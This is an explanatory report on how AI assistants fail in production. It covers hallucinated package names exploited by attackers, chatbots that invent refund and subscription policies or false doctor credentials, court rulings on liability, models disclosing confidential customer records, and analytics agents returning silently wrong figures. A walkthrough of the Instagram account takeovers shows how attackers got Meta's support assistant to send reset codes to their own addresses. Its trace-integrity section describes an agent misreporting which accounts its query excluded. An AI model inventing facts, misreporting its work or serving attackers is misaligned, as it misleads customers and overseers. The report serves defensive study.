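Coding assistants and automation agents often install packages, which are ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. The installation then fails and does little harm if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, it succeeds and may run the attacker's code with the agent's access. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can collect names that popular models often invent and register them in advance, a practice called slopsquatting.

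In research on 2024 models, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the measurement on five leading models and found rates between 3.63% and 5.02%, about the level of the best commercial models two years earlier.

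All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent names, so an attacker could target users of all five with a fairly short list. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. This does not prove that the attackers chose those names because models invent them, since some may have been plausible misspellings.

Smaller models name nonexistent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In Python, 24.7% of the packages they named did not exist. Giving the models relevant package information through retrieval cut this to 11.5%. Some components come with the language and never appear in a registry. Counting these as nonexistent would have raised the 24.7% figure to 32.3%.

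An agent can check that a package name exists before installing it, but this check fails in the most dangerous case, when an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to locally run coding models. Half of the names they flagged as invented were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their examples include "pil" and "faiss", which programmers use in code, although the genuine packages are registered as "pillow" and "faiss-cpu". A reviewer can therefore easily miss such mistakes.

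*PackMonitor* proposes checking package names as the model writes them, so that the model can only produce names from a list. If the list is a whole public registry, a malicious package on it still passes. A company gets more protection by keeping a private registry of packages and versions that its staff have approved, and blocking installation from anywhere else. If the agent then invents a package name, the installation will fail. But someone has to review each new package, and developers may have to wait.

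### What a schema guarantees

Software that acts on model output usually needs it in a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. Many providers can force the output to match a schema, a description of the permitted fields and the type of value in each. At each step, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid result and gives all the others a probability of zero. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an order of £50 and the model produces this request:

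```json
{"order_id": "4417", "action": "refund", "amount": 5000}
```

The request is valid JSON with the right fields, a permitted action, and a numeric amount. The schema does not contain the price of order 4417, so validation against it cannot detect that the amount is wrong. A developer could cap refunds at £500, but a refund of £500 would still pass.

Schemas have some security value. If the only permitted actions are "refund", "replace" and "escalate", the model can't request a password reset through that field. A free-text field can still carry a script to a web page or hostile instructions to another model. Required fields can also cause errors. If the customer never gave an order number, the model may invent one to fill the field, so the schema should allow an empty value.

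Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public report from November 2025 in which correctly formatted requests exposed customers' data. A shop's chatbot took an order number from the visitor's message and passed it to a lookup function, which did not check whether the order belonged to that visitor. Order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited the number of requests, so the person who reported the flaw could obtain other customers' email and delivery addresses. A stricter schema would not have prevented this, because the order numbers were real.

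A safer refund function takes the order number and amount from the model but gets the customer's identity from the login session. It looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to that customer, and rejects any refund that would bring the total above what the customer paid. It has to count earlier refunds, because otherwise ten refunds of £50 would all pass. These checks stop the request for £5,000 whether it came from an attacker or a misplaced decimal point, but they can't determine whether the customer deserves the £50.

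## False statements, leaked records and account takeovers in customer support

Many companies let a support assistant explain their policies, such as who qualifies for a refund, in its own words. They may assume that its explanations are accurate, that it will keep other people's records private, and that some part of the system has confirmed who is asking. All three assumptions can fail without a sophisticated attack.

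### Why a model invents a policy

Suppose a customer asks whether they can return opened headphones, and the shop's help pages don't cover opened goods. The model's training text probably included many returns policies, which tend to give a number of days and a condition or two, so the model is likely to give a similar answer even without the shop's rule. It can reply that it doesn't know, but only if its training and the company's prompt have made that reply more likely than an invented rule.

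A model may generate a sentence about a 30-day limit because a help page in its input contains that limit, or because many other shops have one. The customer sees the same confident sentence either way. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* uses the word "confabulation" for the second case, where the model fills a gap with something plausible.

Retrieval helps a model answer questions that the help pages cover, but it helps less when a customer asks about a policy that doesn't exist, because companies seldom publish which policies they lack.

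In April 2025, an AI support assistant for Cursor, a code editor with AI features, invented a subscription rule, although nobody had attacked it. Cursor had started logging some users out when they switched between computers. When one of them emailed support, the assistant replied as "Sam" and said that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Other users read the reply online and believed it because it explained a fault they could see for themselves, and some announced that they were cancelling. Cursor's staff corrected the statement the same day, a co-founder apologised, and the company began labelling AI replies to support emails.

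### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is probably the best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel.

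Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. The airline refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides still could not agree. Moffatt declined a $200 coupon the airline offered as a goodwill gesture.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

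Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page over the chatbot or have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

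Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The case is better evidence about liability than about language models. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not establish whether the chatbot used AI, and Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An older chatbot that returned an outdated, pre-written answer could have caused the same loss.

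### Later rulings on liability

In May 2026, a German court ruled on a chatbot that Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, used to answer questions and book appointments. Aesthetify described the chatbot as an AI system. In April 2025, a visitor asked it whether the two doctors who run the company, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were.

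The visitor then asked which specialist title the doctors held, and the chatbot replied that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. It called them specialists in aesthetic treatments when asked a third question. These two titles do not exist in Germany, and neither doctor had completed specialist training. The chatbot ended each answer by offering an appointment.

The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, records the company's defence. Aesthetify argued that:

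- the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers
- an outside firm had built it and trained it only on the company's own texts, which made no false claims about the two doctors
- the public knows that AI answers can be wrong and would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate

The second argument shows that a chatbot can make false statements even when its source material is accurate. Aesthetify's website had never called the two doctors specialists, but it had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. Nobody established the cause of the error, but the model may have linked those titles to the wrong people. The first question may also have contributed, since it included the title that the chatbot then confirmed.

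The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as the company's own advertising. It relied on a 2021 ruling about contract-generating software, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company can act through a program even if no person helps produce the individual document. The judges also noted how easily Aesthetify had changed the chatbot after a complaint. The company had added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter to remove that word from answers. The court took this as proof that the company had enough control.

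That is a fair basis for holding the company responsible, but its fix gave it only limited control over what the model said. Aesthetify could suppress a false statement after someone complained about it, but it could not have listed in advance every false statement the model might make about its doctors, prices or treatments. The filter would also remove a specialist title from a true answer about a doctor who holds it.

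The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the original complaint. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, concludes from the ruling that the chatbot is not a third party and that training it on accurate data is no defence. The judgment was not final when Eckert wrote, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

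A second German ruling followed in June. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction to stop Google from making false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defence that users can check the information for themselves. The false statements were about outside businesses, so a company may be liable to people who never used its assistant.

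The law firm DLA Piper had found no similar decision in the United States by mid-June 2026. In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), it describes AB 316, a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether others share the blame.

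DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even if they took care. That goes somewhat further than *Moffatt*, which rested on a finding of carelessness. But Rivers did not explain what precautions would have been enough, so a company can't tell from the decision how much testing would protect it. The Hamm ruling comes closer to strict liability, although it concerned an order to stop making claims rather than compensation for a customer's loss.

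These few cases all support the same conclusion, and the sums so far are small. To limit its exposure, a company can have the assistant show the exact text of a policy and pass the question to a person when the search finds none. It can also use ordinary code to decide any claim for money. The assistant might still misstate the rule, and the company would then have to honour the mistake or defend it.

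### Confidential records in two simulated companies

A support assistant needs access to some customer records, and a company may expect the model to recognise which of them it should not disclose. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on this. The study comes from Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage customer records.

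The researchers created two fictional companies inside Salesforce's software. One sold to other businesses and had 29,101 records, and the other sold to consumers and had 54,569. The models had tools for searching these records. For each company, the researchers gave the models 100 questions on each of 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right team or checking whether a price quote broke a company rule.

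In the single-turn version, the model received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another model played a user who revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what was missing. The headline results were success rates of about 58% for single-turn tasks and 35% for multi-turn tasks. Both figures belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, but they come from different companies:

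| Fictional company | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Sells to consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

The fall was therefore 19 points at one company and 28 at the other. In nine of the 20 failures the researchers examined, the model had not gathered all the information it needed. A support assistant that guesses an order number instead of asking for it would fail in a similar way.

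Another 480 questions were requests for information the agent should have refused to give. Some were for another customer's contact details or orders, and others were for internal performance figures or confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies. A separate model judged whether the agent, in each answer, refused the request or at least recognised that the information was confidential.

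With the standard prompt, no model did so in more than 3% of cases. The researchers then added explicit instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. They also measured how well the models completed two kinds of customer-facing task under each prompt. These are the multi-turn results for the company that sold to businesses:

| Model | Refusals, standard prompt | Refusals, added instructions | Task success, standard prompt | Task success, added instructions |
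|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 28.8% | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 26.7% | 20.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 23.8% | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 17.9% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 23.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 15.4% |
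| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 28.1% |

The instructions raised every model's refusal rate, but all the rates stayed below 50%. Task success fell for seven of the nine models and rose for the other two. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between confidentiality and usefulness.

Their single-turn results make the trade-off look less firm, since task success fell by at most 5.7 points. With the instructions, GPT-4o-mini refused 62.9% of the sensitive requests, up from none, with no change in task success. For most models, the instructions worked less well in longer conversations, perhaps because the conversation drew the model's output away from rules stated at the start.

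A refusal rate near zero also does not mean that the models leaked the information nearly every time, because an agent that searched for another customer's phone number and found nothing would still fail this test. Agents that fail at most ordinary tasks probably fail at many improper ones too. A more capable model with the same low refusal rate would be more dangerous, because it would find what the user asked for.

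These results are from 2025, and companies have largely replaced the models tested. Newer models may handle confidential data better, since GPT-6 Astra misdirected data less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated offices. But OpenAI's tests used different tasks from *CRMArena-Pro* and measured different failures, so they can't show how much higher newer models' refusal rates would be on *CRMArena-Pro*.

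*CRMArena-Pro* also relied on the model to keep information confidential, much as the Lisbon job site did. Row-level rules in the database would have blocked requests for another customer's orders, whatever the model tried to do. They would help less with internal policies, because an assistant may need to read a pricing rule to apply it. For rules like that, the company can have ordinary code calculate the price and give the model only the result.

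### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

Row-level rules work only if the company knows which customer is asking. The customer's identity is hardest to establish in account recovery, because the customer cannot log in. In March 2026, Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets. On the product page, Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions", according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

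Attackers found that they could ask the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. In a video that Krebs on Security (2026) describes, the assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, and the code allowed the attacker to reset the password. The attacker had also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner. The code confirmed that the person in the chat could read email at the new address, but it was not evidence that they owned the account.

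The targets included the accounts of the Obama White House, the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force, and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Attackers posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and took others for their short usernames, which can sell for large sums. Some owners told reporters they could not reach a human at Meta to get their accounts back.

On 5 June, Meta reported the breach to state attorneys general. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), its letter to Nebraska, states that the AI-assisted tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not check whether the address given in the chat matched the one on the account. It therefore sent the reset link to an address unconnected to the account instead of rejecting the request.

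Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes the same explanation from the Maine filing, which gave a national total of 20,225 accounts. Maine's listing dates the incident from 17 April, and Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, so attackers had more than six weeks to exploit it. They may have had longer, because the security blog The CyberSec Guru traced the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

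The takeovers of prominent accounts began on 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the flaw. The system probably treated each reset as an ordinary successful recovery, which may explain why the earlier ones went unnoticed. The Decoder reports that Meta issued an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May, which conflicts with Meta's dates.

### How many accounts, and whether two-factor authentication worked

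Reports disagree about whether 20,225 is the maximum or minimum number of hacked accounts. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that Meta notified "at least" that many people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains why the true number could be smaller. Meta counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool, and were probably entered by an intruder. The real owners may have made some of those resets while recovering their accounts.

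In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls the state's figure of 37 users an upper bound for this reason. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* also calls the national total an upper bound. That is reasonable if Meta counted accounts the same way everywhere, although the total covers only accounts that met Meta's criteria.

A larger figure comes from internal Meta documents. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that the flaw affected about 34,000 accounts, and that attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two totals are compatible if attackers reset the passwords of the remaining 14,000 accounts but could not log in. Two-factor authentication could have kept them out, though the published reports do not confirm this.

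Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta's letter says attackers could log in only to accounts without it, but The Decoder reports that they bypassed it entirely. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, also describes a bypass. According to CPO Magazine, some victims also said attackers had bypassed it.

The evidence that a second factor stopped the attack is stronger. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video said their method failed on accounts with a second factor, and they had little reason to understate what they could do. Meta, which did have a reason to understate it, gave the same account. Some victims may have misremembered their settings or lost their accounts in another way. The CyberSec Guru described a different method, through Facebook's recovery process, that was still circulating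 after the fix.

### Prompt injection or a missing check

The Decoder describes the takeovers as prompt injection and, following The CyberSec Guru, as a confused deputy attack. "Confused deputy" fits well because the assistant could change the email address on an account, which a stranger could not do directly, and did so for the stranger. "Prompt injection" fits less well because the published messages asked for a service the tool was meant to provide and did not need to override any instruction. Willison (2026) thinks the attack "hardly even qualifies" as an injection.

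Imagining a replacement for the model helps compare the two readings. An ordinary web form would have sent the same reset links if the code behind it had not compared the two addresses. A model that resisted every known injection would still have had no reason to refuse, unless it could see the address on the account and had instructions to compare the two. A line of code that rejected any unmatched address would have stopped this attack with either model.

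The missing check therefore explains the breach better than prompt injection does. Meta had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, since it was starting to sell customer-service agents to other businesses. But the explanation still reflects badly on Meta, because confirming the address is a basic part of any password reset. The Decoder also reports that the safeguard was missing from the path the assistant used, which supports Meta's account.

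The AI tool may still have played a part, because connecting an assistant to an existing function can create a second route to that function. Checks built into the old route, such as those in a web form, don't automatically apply to the new one. "Worked properly" is therefore accurate only if "the tool" means the conversation and not the actions it triggered. Developers can avoid this gap by putting the check inside the reset function, so that it runs no matter which program makes the request.

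An assistant can also repeat a mistake very quickly. The 20,225 accounts work out to about 460 a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May. Chatbots can be persuaded and tricked just as human support staff can, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security. But staff who received hundreds of similar requests a day might have discussed them with each other.

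Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, is too pessimistic about the flaw described in Meta's letter. He doubts that Meta's fix is enough. He writes that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and nobody can block them as a class, so chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. But if the reset function accepts only addresses already on the account, no wording can get the assistant to send a link anywhere else.

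The objection is much stronger for customers who have lost access to their old email address. A strict match would lock them out permanently, so a person or an automated system has to judge other evidence of who they are. Attackers can forge that evidence. The CyberSec Guru reported that some attackers fooled Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated selfie videos made from victims' public photos. Meta could send a warning to the old address and wait several days before making the change. This would give the real owner time to object, but it would delay people who need their accounts back urgently.

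Helping those people is a large part of the reason for using an assistant. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. After the breach, it disabled the recovery tool and promised to fix the address check before relaunching it. According to the internal documents, it also paused an experimental chat for forgotten passwords but left its other AI support products running. Leaving them running was reasonable only if the functions behind them already checked who owned the account, and Meta was still reviewing similar recovery processes when it wrote to the attorneys general.

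## Analytics queries that run but return the wrong number

An analytics assistant can make a silent error, giving an employee a wrong figure with no error message or other sign of failure. This can happen without an attacker, and strict permissions don't prevent it, because an assistant can calculate the wrong thing using only tables it is allowed to read.

### From a question to a figure

Suppose a manager asks how much the shop sold in March. As on the Lisbon job site, the model writes a SQL query, software runs it, and the model turns the result into a sentence.

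*ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first collects statistics and sample values from every table, then discards the tables and columns that look irrelevant. It then builds intermediate tables with SQL and finishes the calculation in Python. A poor choice at any of these steps can change the answer.

The database checks that a query follows SQL grammar, that the tables and columns exist, and that the account may read them. A query that runs has passed only those checks. The database cannot check whether the query answers the manager's question, because it never receives the question.

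An analytics agent can run the right query and still give a wrong answer. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs of an internal agent at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. With the more capable of two models, 11 of 150 answers contradicted the results of the agent's own queries.

### Counting the same order more than once

A shop has three orders, and all the items in them are clothing:

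| Order | Order total | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 3 |

The orders total 600. A manager asks for the total value of orders that include clothing. The product category is in a separate table of items, so the model joins the two tables:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
WHERE items.category = 'clothing';
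```

The join produces one row for each item, and each row carries the total of the whole order. Order 2 therefore appears twice and order 3 three times:

$$100 + (2 \times 200) + (3 \times 300) = 1{,}400$$

The database returns 1,400 with no error because adding up a column of joined rows is valid SQL. A correct query first finds the orders that contain clothing, then adds each order's total once. Adding only distinct totals would also return 600 here, but it would leave out an order whenever two orders had the same total.

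Testing can miss this mistake. If every order in the test database had one item, the right and wrong queries would return the same number. For this reason, *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends comparing queries on several databases with different contents.

Similar errors turn up in experiments. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) asked a model for the monthly number of car repair orders, and the model counted the lines on the orders instead. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) used a table that recorded the stock on hand each day. Models often added all the days together, which gave totals about 1,000 times too large. A manager would probably notice an error that large, but if only one order in 20 had a second item, the clothing total would be about 5% too high and would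 look normal.

### Questions with two answers, or none

Suppose customers later return goods worth 50. Revenue is 600 before refunds and 550 after, and a company may have good reasons to use both figures. If a manager asks only for "revenue", the assistant should ask which one the manager means or at least state which one it used. Otherwise, the manager may compare its figure with one that another department calculated the other way.

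Other questions have no answer in the data. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) includes a test that asks for the actual demand for electronics in a week of June 2027. The assistant should explain that the figure doesn't exist yet.

The table lists the main types of error. Several examples come from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), and the others come from Pillai and the test just described.

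| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | The query returns total revenue, but the decision depends on revenue per customer |
| Scope | A compliance report counts all transactions, not only those in the regulated jurisdiction |
| Time window | A medical study selects patients by date of visit instead of date of diagnosis |
| Level of detail | The query counts lines on repair orders as whole orders |
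| Filter | Revenue from paying customers includes warranty repairs |
| No answer in the data | The assistant gives "actual" demand for a future week |

The types overlap. Someone could reasonably classify the compliance error as a missing filter, so error counts from different studies are only roughly comparable.

### Which errors are most common

Wrong filters were the most common source of error in three separate studies. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,066 questions from a real company's finance, treasury, personnel and management work. They classified 982 failures from one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. Wrong filters accounted for 54.6%, wrong scope for 14.4% and wrong aggregation, such as grouping at the wrong level, for 10.0%. The remaining 21% included bad joins and syntax errors, so some of those failures would have been visible.

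*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) classified 288 semantic errors made by four smaller, SQL-specialised models. Wrong filters caused 129 and wrong joins caused 44. In *DRL* (2026), the largest error category for each of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was a broader one that combines filters, joins and aggregation. A missing filter is harder to spot than a broken join because a reader has to know the company's rule to notice that the filter is missing.

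The EntSQL questions depend heavily on such rules. Liao and colleagues tested eight systems, and the best was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a sample of 212 questions, they compared it with human experts who wrote their own SQL:

| Information supplied besides the database description | Claude Code | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| A long business document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
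| The relevant rules, picked out by experts | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Claude Code scored 15.9% across all the questions when it had the document. The experts scored 46.2%, which suggests that finding the right rule in a long document is hard even for them. Even with the rule in hand, the model usually couldn't apply it, while the experts usually could. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

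### How often a returned figure is wrong

Two studies from the second half of 2026 included questions that an assistant should not answer with a number. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, August 2026) tested models on 80 questions about two simulated companies, an online shop and a subscription software business. Half the questions called for a figure, and the rest called for a clarifying question, an explanation that the data could not support an answer, or a refusal to change the database.

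The models were 2024 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Three of the four baselines gave the correct business response 27.5% to 30% of the time. The fourth, the smaller model with no examples or definitions, did so 10% of the time. Lee compared them with his own system, QueryProof, which adds rule checks around the smaller model.

| Result on 80 questions | 32-billion model, prompted directly | QueryProof |
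|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 16 | 24 |
| Correct question, explanation or refusal | 8 | 19 |
| Wrong figure for an answerable question | 4 | 0 |
| Figure given when none was appropriate | 29 | 13 |
| Query failed to run | 16 | 0 |
| No figure, and the wrong response | 7 | 24 |

Lee reports that 75.4% of the larger model's attempted answers were false successes. That count includes the 16 queries that failed to run, which a user would have noticed. Excluding them, 33 of 49 answers, or 67%, were silent errors. Most of these occurred when the model answered questions that needed a different response, and such questions are probably less common in companies than in this test.

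In *AgentOnto* (2027, first released in October 2026), Pan, Zuo and colleagues wrote 606 requests about world development statistics and US air quality and tested them with a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. Four existing methods for turning questions into queries each returned a figure for at least 92% of the requests, but 44.0% to 56.5% of those figures were silent errors.

Only 456 of the 606 requests had an answer in the data. A method that answered all 606 would have been wrong about 25% of the time even if it had written a correct query for each of those 456. Roughly half of the measured errors therefore came from answering requests that had no answer in the data, and the rest from wrong calculations. A different model, gpt-5.6-sol, helped prepare and review the reference answers, so some of those may be wrong too.

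### Results on the strongest models

A high score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a public benchmark of 547 database questions, partly measures agreement with mistakes in the benchmark's own reference queries. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score rose from 23.8% at the benchmark's release to 96.7% in September 2026. It also cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the published reference queries, most often because the people who wrote them had misread the data.

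Two newer benchmarks avoid this by generating a fictional company, so that the correct answers are known exactly. In the first, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, gave agents 27 questions whose rules were all written down. Agents that could run code did very well:

| Model | Correct answers out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 |
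| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 |

Without code, GPT-6 Astra answered only 8. It had to read the records itself instead of writing a program to count them.

The researchers then wrote eight questions that depended on a fact outside the obvious record. In one, a customer's contract record showed a service credit of 0%. On a recorded call, the salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The company owed 15%, but a query of the contracts table would have returned 0 without an error. The best of 12 agents got 18 of 24 attempts right on these questions.

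Argo-Bench is a harder test, with 210 tasks set in a simulated New York food delivery company whose data includes 81 million orders and 235 tables. Agents forecast costs, ban fraudulent accounts and prepare data for dashboards. Of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5 solved the most tasks (34.8%), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (27.6%). Forecasting tasks lowered these results. Opus averaged 35 points out of 100 on forecasts, compared with 85 on dashboards and 90 on financial tasks.

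In the dashboard tasks, a correct format was little evidence of correct values. Across all the models, 66.9% of the data tables that had the required structure scored zero for their values. One task compared discounts for members and non-members. A member whose card was declined lost the benefits after seven days, but the contract stayed on record for weeks. In 24 of the failed runs, the agent relied on the contract dates, and seven of those runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars.

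In another task, agents had to count location reports from couriers' phones. The app sent a report every half hour when a courier was idle, but the database kept only one per hour. GPT-6 Astra noted that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway. A manager who saw only the number on a dashboard would not see that warning.

Both benchmarks come from vendors, the first from Eon and the second from TextQL, which makes data analysis software. Neither study covers models released since September, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Together, the studies suggest that leading models can usually apply a rule that someone has written down but often go wrong when they have to discover the rule themselves.

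### Why a wrong figure is a security matter

A silent error is a loss of integrity. Read-only access prevents the assistant from corrupting the database, but a wrong figure can still end up in a report that people act on.

The damage from a wrong number depends on what people use it to decide. A retailer may keep selling at a loss if it judges a discount by sales that a join has inflated from 600 to 1,400. A fraud team that asks for suspicious payments may get a list that leaves out gift cards, and anyone who discovers the gap can exploit it. Argo-Bench scores fraud decisions by the losses they prevent, minus the revenue lost from customers banned by mistake. On these tasks, Opus averaged 66 points out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 48.

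Errors are especially easy to miss in access reviews, because a list with accounts missing can look like good news. Suppose a company asks which former workers still have active accounts. If the query matches accounts against the staff table, it misses any contractors who were never in that table. The reviewer closes the few accounts listed and leaves the contractors' accounts open.

In regulatory reporting, a company may have to certify the figure. If the certified figure counts transactions in the wrong jurisdiction, the company has made a false statement to its regulator, whatever caused the error.

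Ordinary security monitoring won't detect any of this, since the logs contain only permitted queries that ran successfully. The model's explanation is also an unreliable check. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes an assistant that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query includes them. A reviewer has to look at the query itself, and human reviewers miss errors too. The 2026 studies measured errors on test questions, so they don't establish how much money companies have lost this way.

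### Governed definitions and rule checks

The remedy that most of these studies propose starts with an approved definition of each business figure. For net revenue, the definition might specify:

- the formula, which is order totals minus refunds
- the level of detail, with each order counted once
- the required filters, which leave out cancelled and test orders
- the tables the query may join, and on which columns

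Data teams call a collection of such definitions a semantic layer. The simplest way to use one is to add it to the model's input as text. The model can still ignore it, much as it can ignore a rule in the system prompt.

QueryProof, a stricter system, also enforces the definitions with ordinary code. Its software first looks up the business terms in the question. It continues if a term matches one definition, as "gross revenue" does, but asks the user to choose if a term matches two, as "revenue" does. The model then writes a query, and the software checks the tables, columns and joins before running it. Afterwards, the software checks that the query applied the required filters and dates, and that the result is not empty or impossible.

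Four studies measured the gain. The percentages below are shares of correct responses. For Lee and for Pan, Zuo and colleagues, correct responses include asking a question or declining to answer when that was the right thing to do.

| Study and model | No definitions | Definitions as text | Definitions with enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% | Not tested |
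| Pillai: Claude Opus 4.8, vehicle safety data | 65% | 68% | 97–100% |
| Pan, Zuo and colleagues: gpt-5.6-terra | 23.3% | 51.4% | 95.9% |
| Lee: Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 10% | 30% | 53.7% |

All of these researchers tested their own method or a type of product their employer sells. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a semantic layer vendor. Pillai and Lee each wrote the system they tested, and AgentOnto was already in commercial use. The studies' agreement is still good evidence that definitions help, but the size of the gain is less certain.

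Some of the comparisons also favoured the new system. Pillai gave the join rules and the user's access limits only to the version with enforced checks, so part of its lead came from extra information. The access limits also kept that version from returning rows the user was not allowed to see. Lee found that five phrases in QueryProof's word list could only have come from the test questions, and removed them before the final run. When he allowed for the similarity between questions, the advantage over the larger model was no longer statistically clear.

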